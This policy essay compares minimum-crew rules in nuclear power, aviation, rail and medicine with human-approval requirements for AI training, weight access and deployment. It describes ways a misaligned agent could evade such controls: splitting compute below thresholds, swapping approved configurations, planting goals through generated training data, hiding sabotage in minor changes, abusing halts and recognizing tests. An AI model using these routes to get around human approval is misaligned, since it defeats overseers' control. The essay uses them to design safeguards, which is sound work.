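How much the company has to justify depends on the type of plant. In an "interaction-dependent-mitigation" plant, operators have to act to bring some accidents under control. The NRC licenses them individually, and the company must show that it has enough of them to maintain the safety functions. A "self-reliant-mitigation" plant can control accidents without operators' help. Its operators work under a general license, which the regulations grant to anyone who meets the conditions, without an application to the NRC. The company trains and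 examines them through NRC-approved programs and, according to the text of section 53.805 reproduced by CustomsMobile, reports their names to the NRC every year.

Self-reliant plants must still have enough staff to monitor fueled reactors continually and to ensure that someone is always responsible for the plant, which means several employees for each round-the-clock post. Operators must be able to start a shutdown immediately from wherever they are working, which may be outside a traditional control room. A licensed operator with no other duties must also supervise changes to the core, except at plants that can refuel while running at power.

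The shutdown requirement gives operators the means to stop the reactor, but they also need to know when to do so. NuScale's training sets a low threshold. As Bley describes it, an operator should trip (immediately shut down) any module that becomes confusing or burdensome, leave it to cool passively and concentrate on the others. Asking operators to do this without first proving that something is wrong is easier when a shutdown is safe and loses only a twelfth of the plant's output. Pausing a training run can also cause fairly little disruption, since developers save copies of the model along the way and can resume from the last one. The low threshold may therefore be one of the easier practices for an AI company to copy.

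Part 53 also reserves one decision for licensed operators. In an emergency, a plant may depart from its license conditions if this is immediately necessary to protect the public and no permitted action would clearly work. A senior operator, or a generally licensed operator at a self-reliant plant, must approve the departure beforehand. An executive without the license cannot approve it. The requirements are looser for plants that automatically adjust their output to follow electricity demand. These plants must be able to refuse a demand that could endanger them, but an automated system can do this. The distinction seems sensible because engineers can program the limits on a routine adjustment in advance, whereas breaking the rules in an unforeseen emergency calls for judgment.

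### How far the analogy goes for AI

The order in which these rules developed is worth copying. The NRC started with a crude minimum number of operators, later built a method for testing exceptions, and only then let companies routinely propose their own crews. A regulator that began by letting AI developers write their own staffing plans would have no experience of judging such plans and no default to apply when a plan was unconvincing. Even a somewhat arbitrary minimum would give developers a reason to produce evidence for an exception.

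NuScale could justify three operators because it could list their tasks, set time limits and watch crews attempt them. Some work at AI companies is similar, such as that of OpenAI's reviewers, who already have a 30-minute limit for pausing flagged agents. A company could stage several such alerts at once, at night and with part of the dashboard broken, and see how many reviewers it takes to meet the deadline. This would give a defensible minimum number of incident responders. The method would work much less well for deciding whether to release a new model, because there is no natural time limit and the people running the exercise would not know the right answer either.

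AI development also lacks an agreed list of safety functions. Reactor engineers know that they must control the chain reaction, cool the fuel and contain the radioactive material, so they can check whether a staffing plan leaves anything out. A first list for AI might include securing the weights, being able to halt agents, keeping monitoring on and preventing release before testing. But nobody can show that such a list is complete, and a developer would be tempted to define each function so that its existing systems already perform it.

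I would expect the hardest disputes to be over what replaces the operators.

NuScale needs few people because gravity and convection cool its reactors, and neither can mislead anyone about what it is doing. An AI developer asking for a smaller crew would cite its AI monitors. These are automation in Part 53's terms, and because they may have blind spots, a regulator should not give them the credit that the NRC gives to passive cooling.

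The NRC designed its staffing rules to ensure that competent operators are available in an accident, not to restrain the plant's owner. The operators work for the owner, which presumably wants to avoid accidents too. Individual licenses do limit the owner slightly, because it may be able to replace a difficult operator, but only with someone else the NRC has licensed. General licenses weaken even this limit, because the owner trains and examines its own operators. A mandate meant to constrain the leaders of an AI company would have to do the opposite of Part 53 and give outsiders more say over who qualifies as an approver, and perhaps over who gets the job.

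## Minimum crews on aircraft, trains and ships

Most airline crew rules, like the nuclear ones, guard against accidents. But after a copilot deliberately crashed an airliner in 2015, European regulators also tried to use a minimum crew to protect against insiders.

US airlines must fly with at least two pilots, regardless of how much of the flying the autopilot does. The airline must name one as pilot in command and the other as second in command, under section 121.385 of the Code of Federal Regulations (*Composition of flight crew*, 2010). CustomsMobile's copy from February 2026 has the same wording. The airline must also meet any higher minimum in the aircraft's certificate or flight manual, and it can't count one person as filling two licensed jobs at once. Smaller commercial operators need a second in command on any aircraft with ten or more passenger seats, according to eCFR's *Composition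 of flight crew*.

Under separate rules for aircraft design, a manufacturer has to show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that its proposed crew can handle the work. The factors, which CustomsMobile reproduces, include how well the automation isolates faults, the radio and navigation workload, and the chance that one emergency leads to another. They also include a crew member's incapacitation, but only where the operating rules already require two pilots. Even if a manufacturer proved that one person could handle the workload, airlines would therefore still need two. Better automation can't lower that minimum unless the law changes. A statute for AI developers could likewise set a minimum crew separately from any assessment of how many people the work requires.

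In normal flight, one pilot controls the aircraft while the other typically handles the radio and checks what the first is doing. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a US pilots' union, says the monitoring pilot also watches for errors or declining mental sharpness and can quickly take over if a colleague falls ill. Automation can do much of the work, but it is harder to replace a second pilot who can notice that the first is confused, or land the plane if the first collapses.

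### From three crew members to two

Many airliners once carried a third crew member, usually a flight engineer who looked after the engines and other systems. In August 1980 the FAA certified the new McDonnell Douglas DC-9-80 jet for a crew of two. The pilots' union, ALPA, objected strongly. President Reagan appointed a task force in March 1981, after an agreement with the union averted a walkout, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*.

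The unions argued that automated systems were less reliable than manufacturers claimed and often added to the workload. They said a third person could help when the cockpit got busy, look out for other aircraft and step in if a pilot fell ill. Manufacturers and airlines replied that a third person with little to do would get bored and distract the other two. In *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981) refused to dismiss either side as merely protecting jobs or profits.

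They could compare real records because two-person jets had flown in the United States since the mid-1960s and accounted for 42% of scheduled airline passenger departures in 1980. Their staff collected records of 230 accidents on scheduled US passenger jets and classed 74 as crew-related, meaning investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor.

| Accidents on US passenger jets, 1971–1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
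|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

The only statistically significant difference is in the top row, and it favors smaller crews, but most of it came from turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747, which had a crew of three. The bottom row favors larger crews. Boeing had used its own figures to claim that two-person crews were safer. The task force accepted the figures but not the claim, because in many of the accidents another crew member would have had no time to act.

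Some evidence favored keeping the third crew member. In voluntary incident reports, two-person crews seemed to stray from their assigned altitude more often than three-person crews. Of the near collisions that three-person crews reported noticing in time to take evasive action, the third member saw the other aircraft first in 37%. That is close to the 33% expected if all three were equally likely to see it first, and it can't show whether the pilots would have seen the aircraft a moment later anyway.

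McLucas and colleagues concluded that the two safety records were statistically indistinguishable and that two-person crews were therefore "at least as safe". The second claim goes slightly too far, because failing to find a difference in rare accidents does not prove that none exists. Still, two-person crews had made more than 19 million departures, which limits how much less safe they could have been. The accident files could not resolve the question because no investigator had considered crew size as a cause.

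The task force endorsed the DC-9-80's certification and expected that two people could also fly the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310. It wanted the FAA to add working airline pilots to its certification teams and to test crews with combinations of broken equipment. It also noticed that pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to, which is a good reason not to set minimum crews by asking the people who do the work.

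AI regulators have no comparable record. To get one, they would need companies with different numbers of reviewers to report incidents in the same way for several years and to say whether another reviewer could have made a difference.

### The attempt to leave one pilot alone

Aircraft manufacturers later approached the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) about reducing crews further. EASA studied two ideas. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other rests. In single-pilot operations, a possible later step, one pilot flies the whole trip. Either would have to be at least as safe as flying with two pilots.

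The first idea is attractive because long-haul flights now carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns resting. If one pilot could fly alone during cruise while the other rested, two might be enough. Counting the pilots on board would not distinguish such a flight from an ordinary two-pilot flight.

Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) assessed solo cruising for EASA in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*. The assessment drew on a survey of pilots, experiments in A320 and A350 simulators, and a review of 25 situations, from a routine radio call to a fire or a hijacking. The solo period studied lasted 150 minutes.

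In the A320 experiment, 80% of the crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off. Pilots struggle to stay awake even when they are not alone. In a survey by the European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents European pilots, three in four reported microsleep in the cockpit, according to *ECA sieht kaum Fortschritte beim Ermüdungsmanagement der Airlines*. Tired pilots may have been more likely to answer a union survey about fatigue, but even a much lower figure would be worrying if nobody else in the cockpit were awake.

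Waking the resting pilot does not immediately restore a crew of two, because sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can impair thinking for up to 35 minutes. Most participants in the failure tests found it hard to follow a procedure that kept the woken pilot out of decisions for a fixed time, and thought it especially unrealistic when that pilot was the captain. Some emergencies also leave too little time for the grogginess to pass. After a rapid loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, the resting pilot would have about 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness to wake up, understand the problem and put on a mask.

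More reassuringly, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a solo period. But the pilot who had been resting was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began, and few crews took part.

The solo pilot may also fall ill. In a 1971 experiment, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues found no device that could do as well. A colleague can see sweating or closing eyes and ask a question. Software that looks for illogical commands has little to check during a quiet cruise, when the pilot may have no reason to touch the controls. A flight attendant who looked in every 15 minutes would notice a complete collapse, though possibly late, and might miss confusion.

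Cross-checking is just as hard to replace. In one simulated flight, a lone pilot dealing with a medical emergency chose the wrong diversion airport. Nobody corrected the mistake until the other pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. The research also identified toilet breaks as an obstacle, because the pilot flying has to stay strapped in for the whole solo period and healthy pilots need the toilet about every two hours on average.

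Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated", but they did not show that solo cruising is dangerous. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the supporting systems they planned to install, so the researchers could not estimate how well those systems would work. As with the NRC's exemptions, whoever wanted the smaller crew had to supply the proof.

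AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025) describes the result as a pause pending more research and new technology. EASA had already moved its target date for reduced crews from 2027 to 2030, according to Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. EASA now wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit", with tools that reduce workload and monitor pilots' alertness, and to prove it on flights that still have two pilots. AI companies could test automated reviewers the same way, by running them alongside human reviewers and recording what each misses, before anyone proposes removing the humans.

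The dispute over single-pilot airliners continues. In *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025), AFM.aero attributes the pause partly to opposition from unions such as ALPA and expects Airbus to continue its research. In *Maintain Pilot Staffing Levels*, ALPA claims that more than a decade of NASA and FAA work shows that the risks far outweigh any benefits. FLYER reported that the ECA thinks the idea has stalled only temporarily.

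### A second person in the cockpit after Germanwings

On March 24, 2015, the copilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 waited until the captain had left the cockpit, locked the door and flew the aircraft into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The captain could not force his way back in because airlines had reinforced their cockpit doors after the September 11 attacks to keep hijackers out. The flight had two qualified pilots, as the law required, but the requirement gave no protection once the copilot was alone in the cockpit.

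Three days later, EASA issued a temporary recommendation that airlines keep at least two crew members in the cockpit at all times, including at least one qualified pilot. When one pilot went to the toilet, a flight attendant could take his place. She did not need to know how to fly, because the most useful thing she could do was open the door to let him back in. This made the safeguard much cheaper than a third pilot, but also weaker, since a pilot determined to crash might overpower her or bring the plane down before his colleague could get back to the controls.

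In a position paper, the ECA (2016), which represents pilots, objected that measures like this one had not come from a structured assessment of threats and risks. It also pointed out that such a crash was extremely rare.

EASA then surveyed the industry. Its *Summary of survey results* (2016) covers nearly 3,800 responses, 86% of them from individual pilots, whose answers matched those of their unions. To keep pilots from dominating the results, EASA also analyzed a group of 268 respondents, which included every airline, national authority and trade association that had replied and samples of the rest. Of these, 165 did not consider the measure effective and appropriate, 81 did and 22 had no opinion. EASA cautioned that the respondents might not represent the industry.

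Among the new risks, critics most often named harm to security. They also complained of new safety hazards, distraction, stress and extra work for cabin crew, and said that some airlines had never explained what the flight attendant was supposed to do in the cockpit. The security complaint was probably about the swap itself, which lets another person near the controls while the door is open. Adding a guard can add a threat, which is also a problem in two-person control of secrets. Many respondents preferred to address pilots' mental health through better medical and psychological examinations and peer support. Others suggested changing the door procedures or putting a toilet inside the cockpit.

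In July 2016 EASA replaced the recommendation with advice that each airline assess the risks and decide for itself. RTÉ reported that the change followed talks with industry representatives. A spokesman summed up the new assessment as "how well do you know your crew and how well do you control risks". This is a poor test for a rogue insider, because an airline may not know what a copilot is planning. Australia's regulator also left the choice to airlines, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. OPSGROUP (2016), an association for flight operations staff, called the new guidance "kind of loose" and noted that many of the folding seats meant for the second person were awkward to use.

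Ten years later, EASA changed its position again. *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026), issued on May 18, restores two people in the cockpit as the preferred approach, although airlines still do not have to adopt it. The main reason is now the risk that a pilot alone in the cockpit falls ill. EASA cites a 2024 Lufthansa incident in which a copilot lost consciousness while the captain was out of the cockpit, and warns that an aircraft can then fly unmonitored for a long time. EASA also looked at the United States, China and Japan, where the practice is mandatory, and at European airlines that had adopted it voluntarily. In their experience, the side effects did not outweigh the danger of leaving a pilot locked out.

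The 2026 version addresses several earlier complaints. The second person operates the door, must not distract the pilot and may sit in a pilot's seat only if qualified. A flight attendant needs training and more than a year's experience at the airline to fill this role, and the airline should not use the flight's senior attendant, who may have to manage an emergency in the cabin. The recommendation does not apply to aircraft without a spare cockpit seat or to flights with fewer than two cabin crew. National authorities may also accept another arrangement if the airline shows that it is equally safe.

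This was a better basis for a decision than the 2016 opinion survey, but it mostly concerned side effects. Deliberate crashes are so rare that accident rates can't show whether a second person prevents them. A rule meant to stop misconduct by an AI company's leaders would have the same problem, because people would see the delays every week but might never see the benefit.

### Trains and ships

The equivalent dispute over minimum crews on US freight trains has gone on for more than a decade. In July 2013 an unattended oil train rolled downhill into Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, where it derailed and burned, killing 47 people. Its only crew member, an engineer, had parked it for the night. Canadian investigators could not conclude that a second crew member would have prevented the disaster.

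The Federal Railroad Administration proposed a two-person minimum for US train crews in 2016, but admitted it had no conclusive statistics on whether one-person crews were less safe. It withdrew the proposal in 2019. A federal appeals court threw out the withdrawal in 2021, and the agency issued a final rule in April 2024. The rule requires two crew members on most trains. A railroad can seek approval to use one if it submits a risk assessment, and some small railroads may continue their existing one-person operations.

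The agency stressed what the second person does after something goes wrong, such as inspecting a stopped train or meeting emergency services. Railroads replied that many European freight trains have a single driver and that automatic braking now prevents some of the errors a conductor might catch. Both sides may be right, since a second person might do little to prevent crashes but still help a great deal afterward. Railroads soon challenged the rule in federal court, where the agency had to defend it despite having said eight years earlier that it lacked conclusive evidence.

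Ships have no universal minimum crew size. Under SOLAS, the main international treaty on ship safety, the country where a ship is registered sets its minimum crew and issues a minimum safe manning document that lists the required posts and qualifications. This flexibility is useful because ships differ enormously, but it also lets owners seek out less demanding registries. AI companies could similarly seek out less demanding countries if only some adopted a staffing mandate.

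The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, has been developing a code for autonomous ships. Its working group agreed that every such ship, however autonomous, should have a human master who is responsible for it and has the means to intervene, though the master need not be on board. Keeping a named human responsible is a modest requirement for a shipowner. Its value depends on how many ships one master may supervise and whether the master can see enough from shore to know when to intervene.

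### How minimum crews erode and what keeps them in place

Exemptions can gradually weaken a minimum crew rule. The FAA allowed single pilots to fly certain Cessna Citation business jets under special conditions, then withdrew those exemptions in September 2026 after widespread violations and fatal accidents, according to *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets* (2026). How well an exemption works depends on how well the regulator checks that its holders still meet the conditions.

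Redefining the job is harder to notice. A pilot still counts as crew while asleep, and a ship's master keeps that title while ashore. An AI developer could likewise keep an approver's post but reduce the job to approving things without real review. A staffing mandate therefore needs conditions like the NRC's on where people must be and what else they may do.

Repealing a minimum-crew rule outright takes less evidence than one might expect. EASA relaxed the Germanwings recommendation after an opinion survey, and the US railroad agency abandoned its proposal without data showing that one-person crews were equally safe.

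Unions have been the most persistent defenders of minimum crews. ALPA helped force a presidential inquiry in 1981, which went against it, and pilots' unions have fought solo flying ever since. But the ECA, which also opposes solo flying, objected to having a flight attendant in the cockpit to watch a pilot left alone. Unions may have good safety reasons for both positions, but they may not support a safeguard aimed at their own members. Staff at AI developers have no union of comparable strength, so a staffing mandate there would need other defenders.

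Public fear helps too. Passengers can easily picture an empty cockpit, and shock at the Germanwings crash was surely part of why EASA acted within three days. Few people know what an AI company's approval process looks like, and they are unlikely to notice if it loses a reviewer.

The most dependable protection for minimum crews has been a legal duty to prove that a smaller crew is equally safe. In 1981, advocates of two-person crews could cite 14 years of flights, and airlines eventually dropped the third crew member. Manufacturers that wanted to let one pilot fly alone during cruise had no such record in 2025, and the second pilot stayed. An AI company could eventually build a similar case for removing a reviewer who only catches errors, but years without a scandal would not prove that it no longer needed someone whose job is to stop a rogue executive.

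## Making a human necessary in training, weight access and deployment

An airline crew rule can simply require two pilots in the cockpit, because all the flying happens there. But an engineer or agent with the right permissions can start, change or copy an AI model from almost any terminal, so a staffing mandate for AI developers has to name the steps that cannot go ahead without a human.

Pistillo and colleagues suggest that policymakers draw up a standard list of reserved decisions. Their candidates are approving a costly pre-training run, scaling up experiments, building on a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model), deploying a model internally or externally, weakening the oversight of agents, going ahead or pausing based on a risk assessment, and retiring or replacing a model. A wrong decision on any of these would have severe effects or be hard to reverse. The table below adds access to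 the weights and changes to a model's training objective and data, which are not among their examples but can also do lasting harm. It also lists a control that could hold each step until a human acts.

| Operation | Reserved decision | What holds the step if no human acts |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Start a large run or scale one up | The cluster gives no chips to a large job without a signed approval |
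| Training | Change the objective, the reward signals or the sources of data | The run works only with settings that a human has signed |
| Training | Use a checkpoint to build a successor | Training software will not load an unsigned checkpoint |
| Weight access | Copy the weights, or let a person or agent read them | The weights stay encrypted until enough key holders act |
| Deployment | Put a model to work inside the company, or give it new permissions | Internal servers will not run it, or its old permissions stay in force |
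| Deployment | Release a model to the public | The previous model stays in service |
| Deployment | Weaken monitoring or other safeguards | The safeguard stays on, and temporary exceptions expire |
| All three | Restart after a safety halt | The system stays halted |

The last row differs from the Apollo paper, which gives shutdowns of agents and training runs as an example of decisions to reserve for humans. Under that rule, an automated monitor that detected a problem overnight would have to wait for a person before halting the run. It seems better to let monitors and any employee on duty halt a run, and to require human approval only for restarting it. An agent could abuse this by repeatedly halting a safety project it wanted to delay, so people would still need to check who or what ordered each halt. A human signature does make sense for permanently deleting a model.

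### Training

Researchers, or agents working for them, choose a model's design, data and objective, test them in small experiments, and write a configuration file with the settings for the full run. Someone then requests a large block of computing time from the scheduler, the software that allocates a company's chips. That request is the natural place to require a human, since a large run cannot start without it.

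The approval must cover one particular run. Otherwise an agent could get a harmless configuration approved and swap in another. The usual solution is for the approver to sign a hash of the configuration file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. The scheduler checks the fingerprint before it releases any chips, so a file edited after approval will be rejected.

But requiring a person to sign off on every start would be unworkable. Meta reported in 2024 that the training of its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips stopped 466 times in 54 days, or between eight and nine times a day, mostly because of hardware faults. Since the settings do not change when a run resumes, the original signature can cover these restarts.

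A training run that is already under way will continue by default, whether or not anyone is watching. Its approval could therefore expire after, say, two weeks, and the run would then save a checkpoint and stop unless a human had renewed the approval. If the approver forgot, the company would lose some computing time.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan et al., 2025) recommends a looser form of control, in which developers have tools to detect agents misusing computing power, for instance by starting unauthorized training runs, and a plan to restrict or shut down those agents. Detection is easier to introduce because it does not slow down legitimate work, but if the monitor misses an unauthorized run or nobody responds, the run continues. The paper also mentions limiting the computing power available to experiments, which would be a tighter control because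 an agent that reaches its limit has to ask for more.

Changes to the objective or the data need separate approval because they can transform a model's behavior without making the run larger. Clymer and colleagues describe how a misaligned agent could generate large amounts of training text that plants dangerous knowledge or goals in the next model. Nobody could read all of that text before approving it. But a person could approve its source, including which model wrote it, what instructions that model had and how the company filtered the results, and then read a random sample.

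A company can use a checkpoint to build a successor by training it further, or by having it write or grade the training material for another model. A mandate for human approval should cover both, or a company could avoid it by training each new model from scratch on material that the old one wrote or graded. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute RAND, finds that no disclosed AI system yet sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. A rule on checkpoints would therefore mostly formalize a decision that people still make, and introducing it now should be easier than restoring human control later.

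### Drawing the line between minor and major decisions

In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists from different countries, called for a rule that AI must not copy or upgrade itself unless people explicitly agree and help. Taken literally, this would cover much of the daily work at companies where agents write most of the code. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear what counts as meaningful approval.

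Some supporters of human control would object to a rule that broad. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a personal post by an OpenAI employee, backs laws to keep humans in control of AI development "not just in name but in actual fact". It also warns against treating every use of AI to improve AI as dangerous, since the field has long worked that way.

A threshold based on the amount of computation is the easiest to enforce, because the scheduler can measure it. Engineers count computation in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a run. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals related to international AI agreements, only four of which set numerical thresholds. Their thresholds for licensing or monitoring range from 10²² to 10²⁵ FLOP and those for a ban from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, a thousandfold spread in each case. A company's internal threshold serves a different purpose from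 a treaty's and could reasonably differ, but the disagreement among the proposals suggests that there is no natural boundary.

An agent can stay below any per-run compute threshold by splitting the work into smaller runs. Suppose a human must approve any run above 10²⁵ FLOP, and an agent launches 20 runs of 6 × 10²³ FLOP, each starting from the previous run's checkpoint. Each run uses 6% of the limit, but together they use 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To prevent this, the rule would have to apply to the total computation behind each checkpoint, including earlier runs. Agents that can coordinate would also need a shared budget, or they could divide the work among themselves.

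The amount of computation a training run uses is also a poor guide to its importance. One of the four proposals partly accounts for this by separately banning post-training above 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of its limit for training as a whole. That ban still would not cover a brief adjustment to the reward signal that made a model more willing to deceive its users.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) offers a better unit for this purpose. It defines a "contribution" as a meaningful piece of research work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a new dataset, a different training recipe or the conclusion of an experiment. One contribution may consist of hundreds of code changes or simultaneous agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it. Splitting a job into small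 pieces does not get around this definition. However, a scheduler cannot measure purpose and effect, so a person has to judge them.

A workable rule would probably combine the two approaches. It could set a computing limit that software enforces and a short list of subjects that need a human regardless of size: reward signals, training data written by models, safety tests, monitoring and agents' permissions.

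Repeating an approved experiment with different random numbers is a minor change, and so is making code run faster on the chips. Lowering a monitor's sensitivity is major even if it takes one line. Adding a small amount of new training text is harder to classify, because the text might be a routine batch of public-domain books or the work of the agent proposing it. A person, not an agent, should decide unclear cases, since a misaligned agent would call its own change minor.

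A misaligned agent could still hide sabotage in changes that look minor. Random checks would help, and Bodkin and colleagues propose a strict version. Independent auditors would pick a contribution and question the people responsible for it, who could not use AI while answering. Together, they would have to show a thorough understanding of the design, the process and how the code behaves, and good familiarity with the results. They would not have to explain the model's behavior in terms of its internal numbers, which nobody in the industry can fully do. If they failed, they would have to stop development of that contribution and any release that depended on it until they had fixed the problem. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's authority to release anything.

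The audits would force a company to keep enough people to understand its work, without specifying how many. But they happen after the work is done and cover only a sample of it, so they would not replace approval of the largest decisions.

Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, some of whom raised a more general objection: they doubted that anyone could define effective red lines for automated research. One complained that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger behind it. This objection is stronger against a ban than against a staffing mandate, because a ban that covers the wrong project stops it, while a misplaced approval requirement takes up some of a reviewer's time.

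### Deployment

Internal deployment can happen gradually. A testing team may use a new model first, then the rest of the research staff, then agents that can run experiments, and eventually agents that can change the training code. Someone who signs off at the start knows very little about how the model will be used by the end.

The approval should therefore cover the model's permissions as well as the model itself. Letting evaluators run a new model in an isolated environment needs only a light check, because they have to run it to judge it. Giving the same model access to the company's code would need another signature, and giving it access to training runs would need a third. If nobody signs, the model keeps only the permissions it already has.

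Public release is simpler to control because customers usually get access on an identifiable date. A company that sells access over the internet can withdraw the model later, but one that publishes the weights cannot get back the copies people have downloaded. Publishing weights is therefore one of the clearest cases for requiring a human decision, and arguably more than one signature.

Weakening a safeguard is the easiest deployment decision to overlook. An engineer may widen an agent's permissions to finish an urgent job and forget to narrow them again. Pistillo and colleagues point out that a catalog of AI research tasks from the research group Epoch AI includes decisions such as which experiment to run next and whether to commit large amounts of computing power to a project, but not whether to relax the monitoring of agents. A rule based on that catalog would have the same gap. Exceptions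 to safeguards could expire after a day unless a human renewed them.

### The person who certifies each batch of medicine

Medicine makers in the European Union cannot release a product until a named person, called a Qualified Person, signs for it. Directive 2001/83/EC, the EU's medicines code, requires a manufacturer to have at least one Qualified Person permanently and continuously at its disposal, and a company cannot get a manufacturing license without one. A Qualified Person normally needs at least four years of university education in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry, biology or a related subject, and two years of practical experience at a licensed manufacturer.

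The Qualified Person must ensure that the company made and checked each batch according to the law and to the medicine's marketing authorization, the official permission to sell it. She certifies this in a register, which the company keeps available to inspectors for at least five years. Countries can suspend her while they investigate whether she neglected her duties.

Under Annex 16 of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice, the Qualified Person relies on production records, laboratory results, supplier audits and investigations into anything that went wrong, and does not usually test the tablets herself. Colleagues can do much of this checking for her, but she must have good grounds for trusting the system they work in, and she cannot delegate the certification. The company must keep a batch out of the stock for sale, through physical separation or an electronic block, until she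 has certified it.

An AI company could copy most of this arrangement. A certifier would not need to repeat the agents' work. Software that will not load an unsigned checkpoint would be the equivalent of the block on uncertified batches. A public register would make it harder for executives to claim that no specific person had approved a model.

The comparison is weaker on what the signature means. A Qualified Person checks a batch against specifications a regulator has already accepted, and she does not decide whether the medicine itself is safe enough to sell. A new AI model is more like a new medicine than another batch of an old one. Minor updates to an approved model would be closer to batches, provided that someone could define how much an update can change a model before it counts as a new one.

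A related problem, raised by Bodkin and colleagues, is that the professions that certify people in this way, including drug manufacturing and nuclear operation, work with systems whose underlying principles are well understood, whereas those of AI models are not. A sample of a model's answers may reveal much less about its other answers than a sample of tablets can about the rest of the batch, especially if the model can recognize a test.

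For now, an AI certifier could more honestly vouch for facts about the process. She could certify that named people ran the required tests on this exact file, that monitoring was on throughout and that no serious alarm remained unexplained. Somebody else would still have to judge whether the model was safe enough, but would have much better evidence.

### Two people, or three out of seven

Most people who work with an AI model never need its weights, because they can send requests to servers that hold the weights and return the answers. Human approval matters most when someone wants to copy the weights off those servers, give them to a partner, or let an engineer or agent read the files directly.

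A two-person rule is the traditional protection for operations this sensitive. US missile crews use one to prevent a single officer from launching a nuclear weapon. After Edward Snowden, a contractor with legitimate access, took large numbers of secret files, the director of the National Security Agency said in 2013 that the agency would apply a similar rule to its system administrators. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it required two-party authorization for access to the weights of models under its stricter security standard. The second person is an effective check only if each understands the task well enough to notice when the other does something wrong.

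If a rule requires two specific people, work stops when either is ill. A more flexible rule, k-of-n authorization, lets any *k* of *n* key holders approve a request. Under a 3-of-7 rule, any of 35 groups of three could approve a request, and work can continue with four holders away. But five holders must refuse in order to block a request, because any three who remain could still approve it. In general, blocking a request takes *n* − *k* + 1 people.

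Suppose each of the seven is available 80% of the time, and there is a 5% chance that an attacker has bribed, blackmailed or hacked any given one of them. If these chances are independent, the results are as follows.

| Rule | Refusals needed to block | Chance that enough holders are available | Chance that an attacker controls enough holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 7 | 7 | 99.999% | 30% |
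| Any 3 of 7 | 5 | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| Any 5 of 7 | 3 | 85% | 0.0006% |

Requiring approval from three of the seven holders instead of one makes theft far less likely and reduces availability almost not at all. Requiring five lets a small group of dissenters block an action, but leaves the company unable to act about one time in seven. These estimates assume that the holders are independent, which is optimistic, especially if the same executive hires all seven.

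A company can use different rules for different operations. Approval from three of seven people may be enough for copying weights to a backup site, where the main worry is theft. For publishing the weights, where the worry is a reckless decision by the majority, five of seven would be better because three people could block it. One person should be able to order an emergency halt.

K-of-n keys rely on a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 for splitting a secret number into *n* shares so that any *k* of them recover it. For a 3-of-7 rule, a computer picks a curve *y* = *s* + *ax* + *bx*², in which *s* is the secret and *a* and *b* are random, and gives each holder one point on it. It takes at least three points to determine the curve. If *s* = 11, *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, the first three holders receive the values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 16, 25 and 38, and can recover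 the secret by calculating 3 × 16 − 3 × 25 + 38 = 11. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which two shares give no information about the secret.

The computer that combines the shares then has the whole key and could keep it. Organizations with a lot to protect therefore store the key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses the key without ever releasing it. The holders use their cards only to switch the device on.

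### The ceremony for the internet's root key

The internet's address system has used such an arrangement since 2010. When someone types in a web address, computers look up where to find the site, and digital signatures help them detect forged answers. The chain of signatures starts from a single root key, which the nonprofit ICANN looks after at two sites, in Virginia and California.

About four times a year, ICANN holds a ceremony at one of these sites to use the key. Each site has seven crypto officers, volunteers from the internet community who do not work for ICANN. They keep the keys to deposit boxes containing the smart cards that activate the hardware module, and at least three officers must take part. ICANN's staff control the building and the safes, so neither group can use the root key alone. Everyone follows a published script, and ICANN streams the event online. Seven other people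 hold what is needed to restore a backup of the key, and five of them must take part to restore it.

The ceremony shows that a k-of-n rule can work for years on something important, and also how an emergency can weaken one. When the pandemic made travel difficult in April 2020, some officers sent their keys to ICANN in advance and watched remotely while staff opened the boxes. ICANN also produced enough signatures for nine months instead of the usual three, so it would not have to repeat this soon. The response was sensible and fairly open, but the officers no longer had to be physically present for that ceremony. An AI company under pressure would find it just as convenient to collect its approvers' keys.

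If the crypto officers stopped coming, the signatures would eventually expire and many internet lookups would fail, so ICANN has a strong reason to find a way around an absence. An AI company should avoid creating the same incentive for itself. If nobody approves a new copy of the weights, the old copies can keep serving customers and only the new project is delayed.

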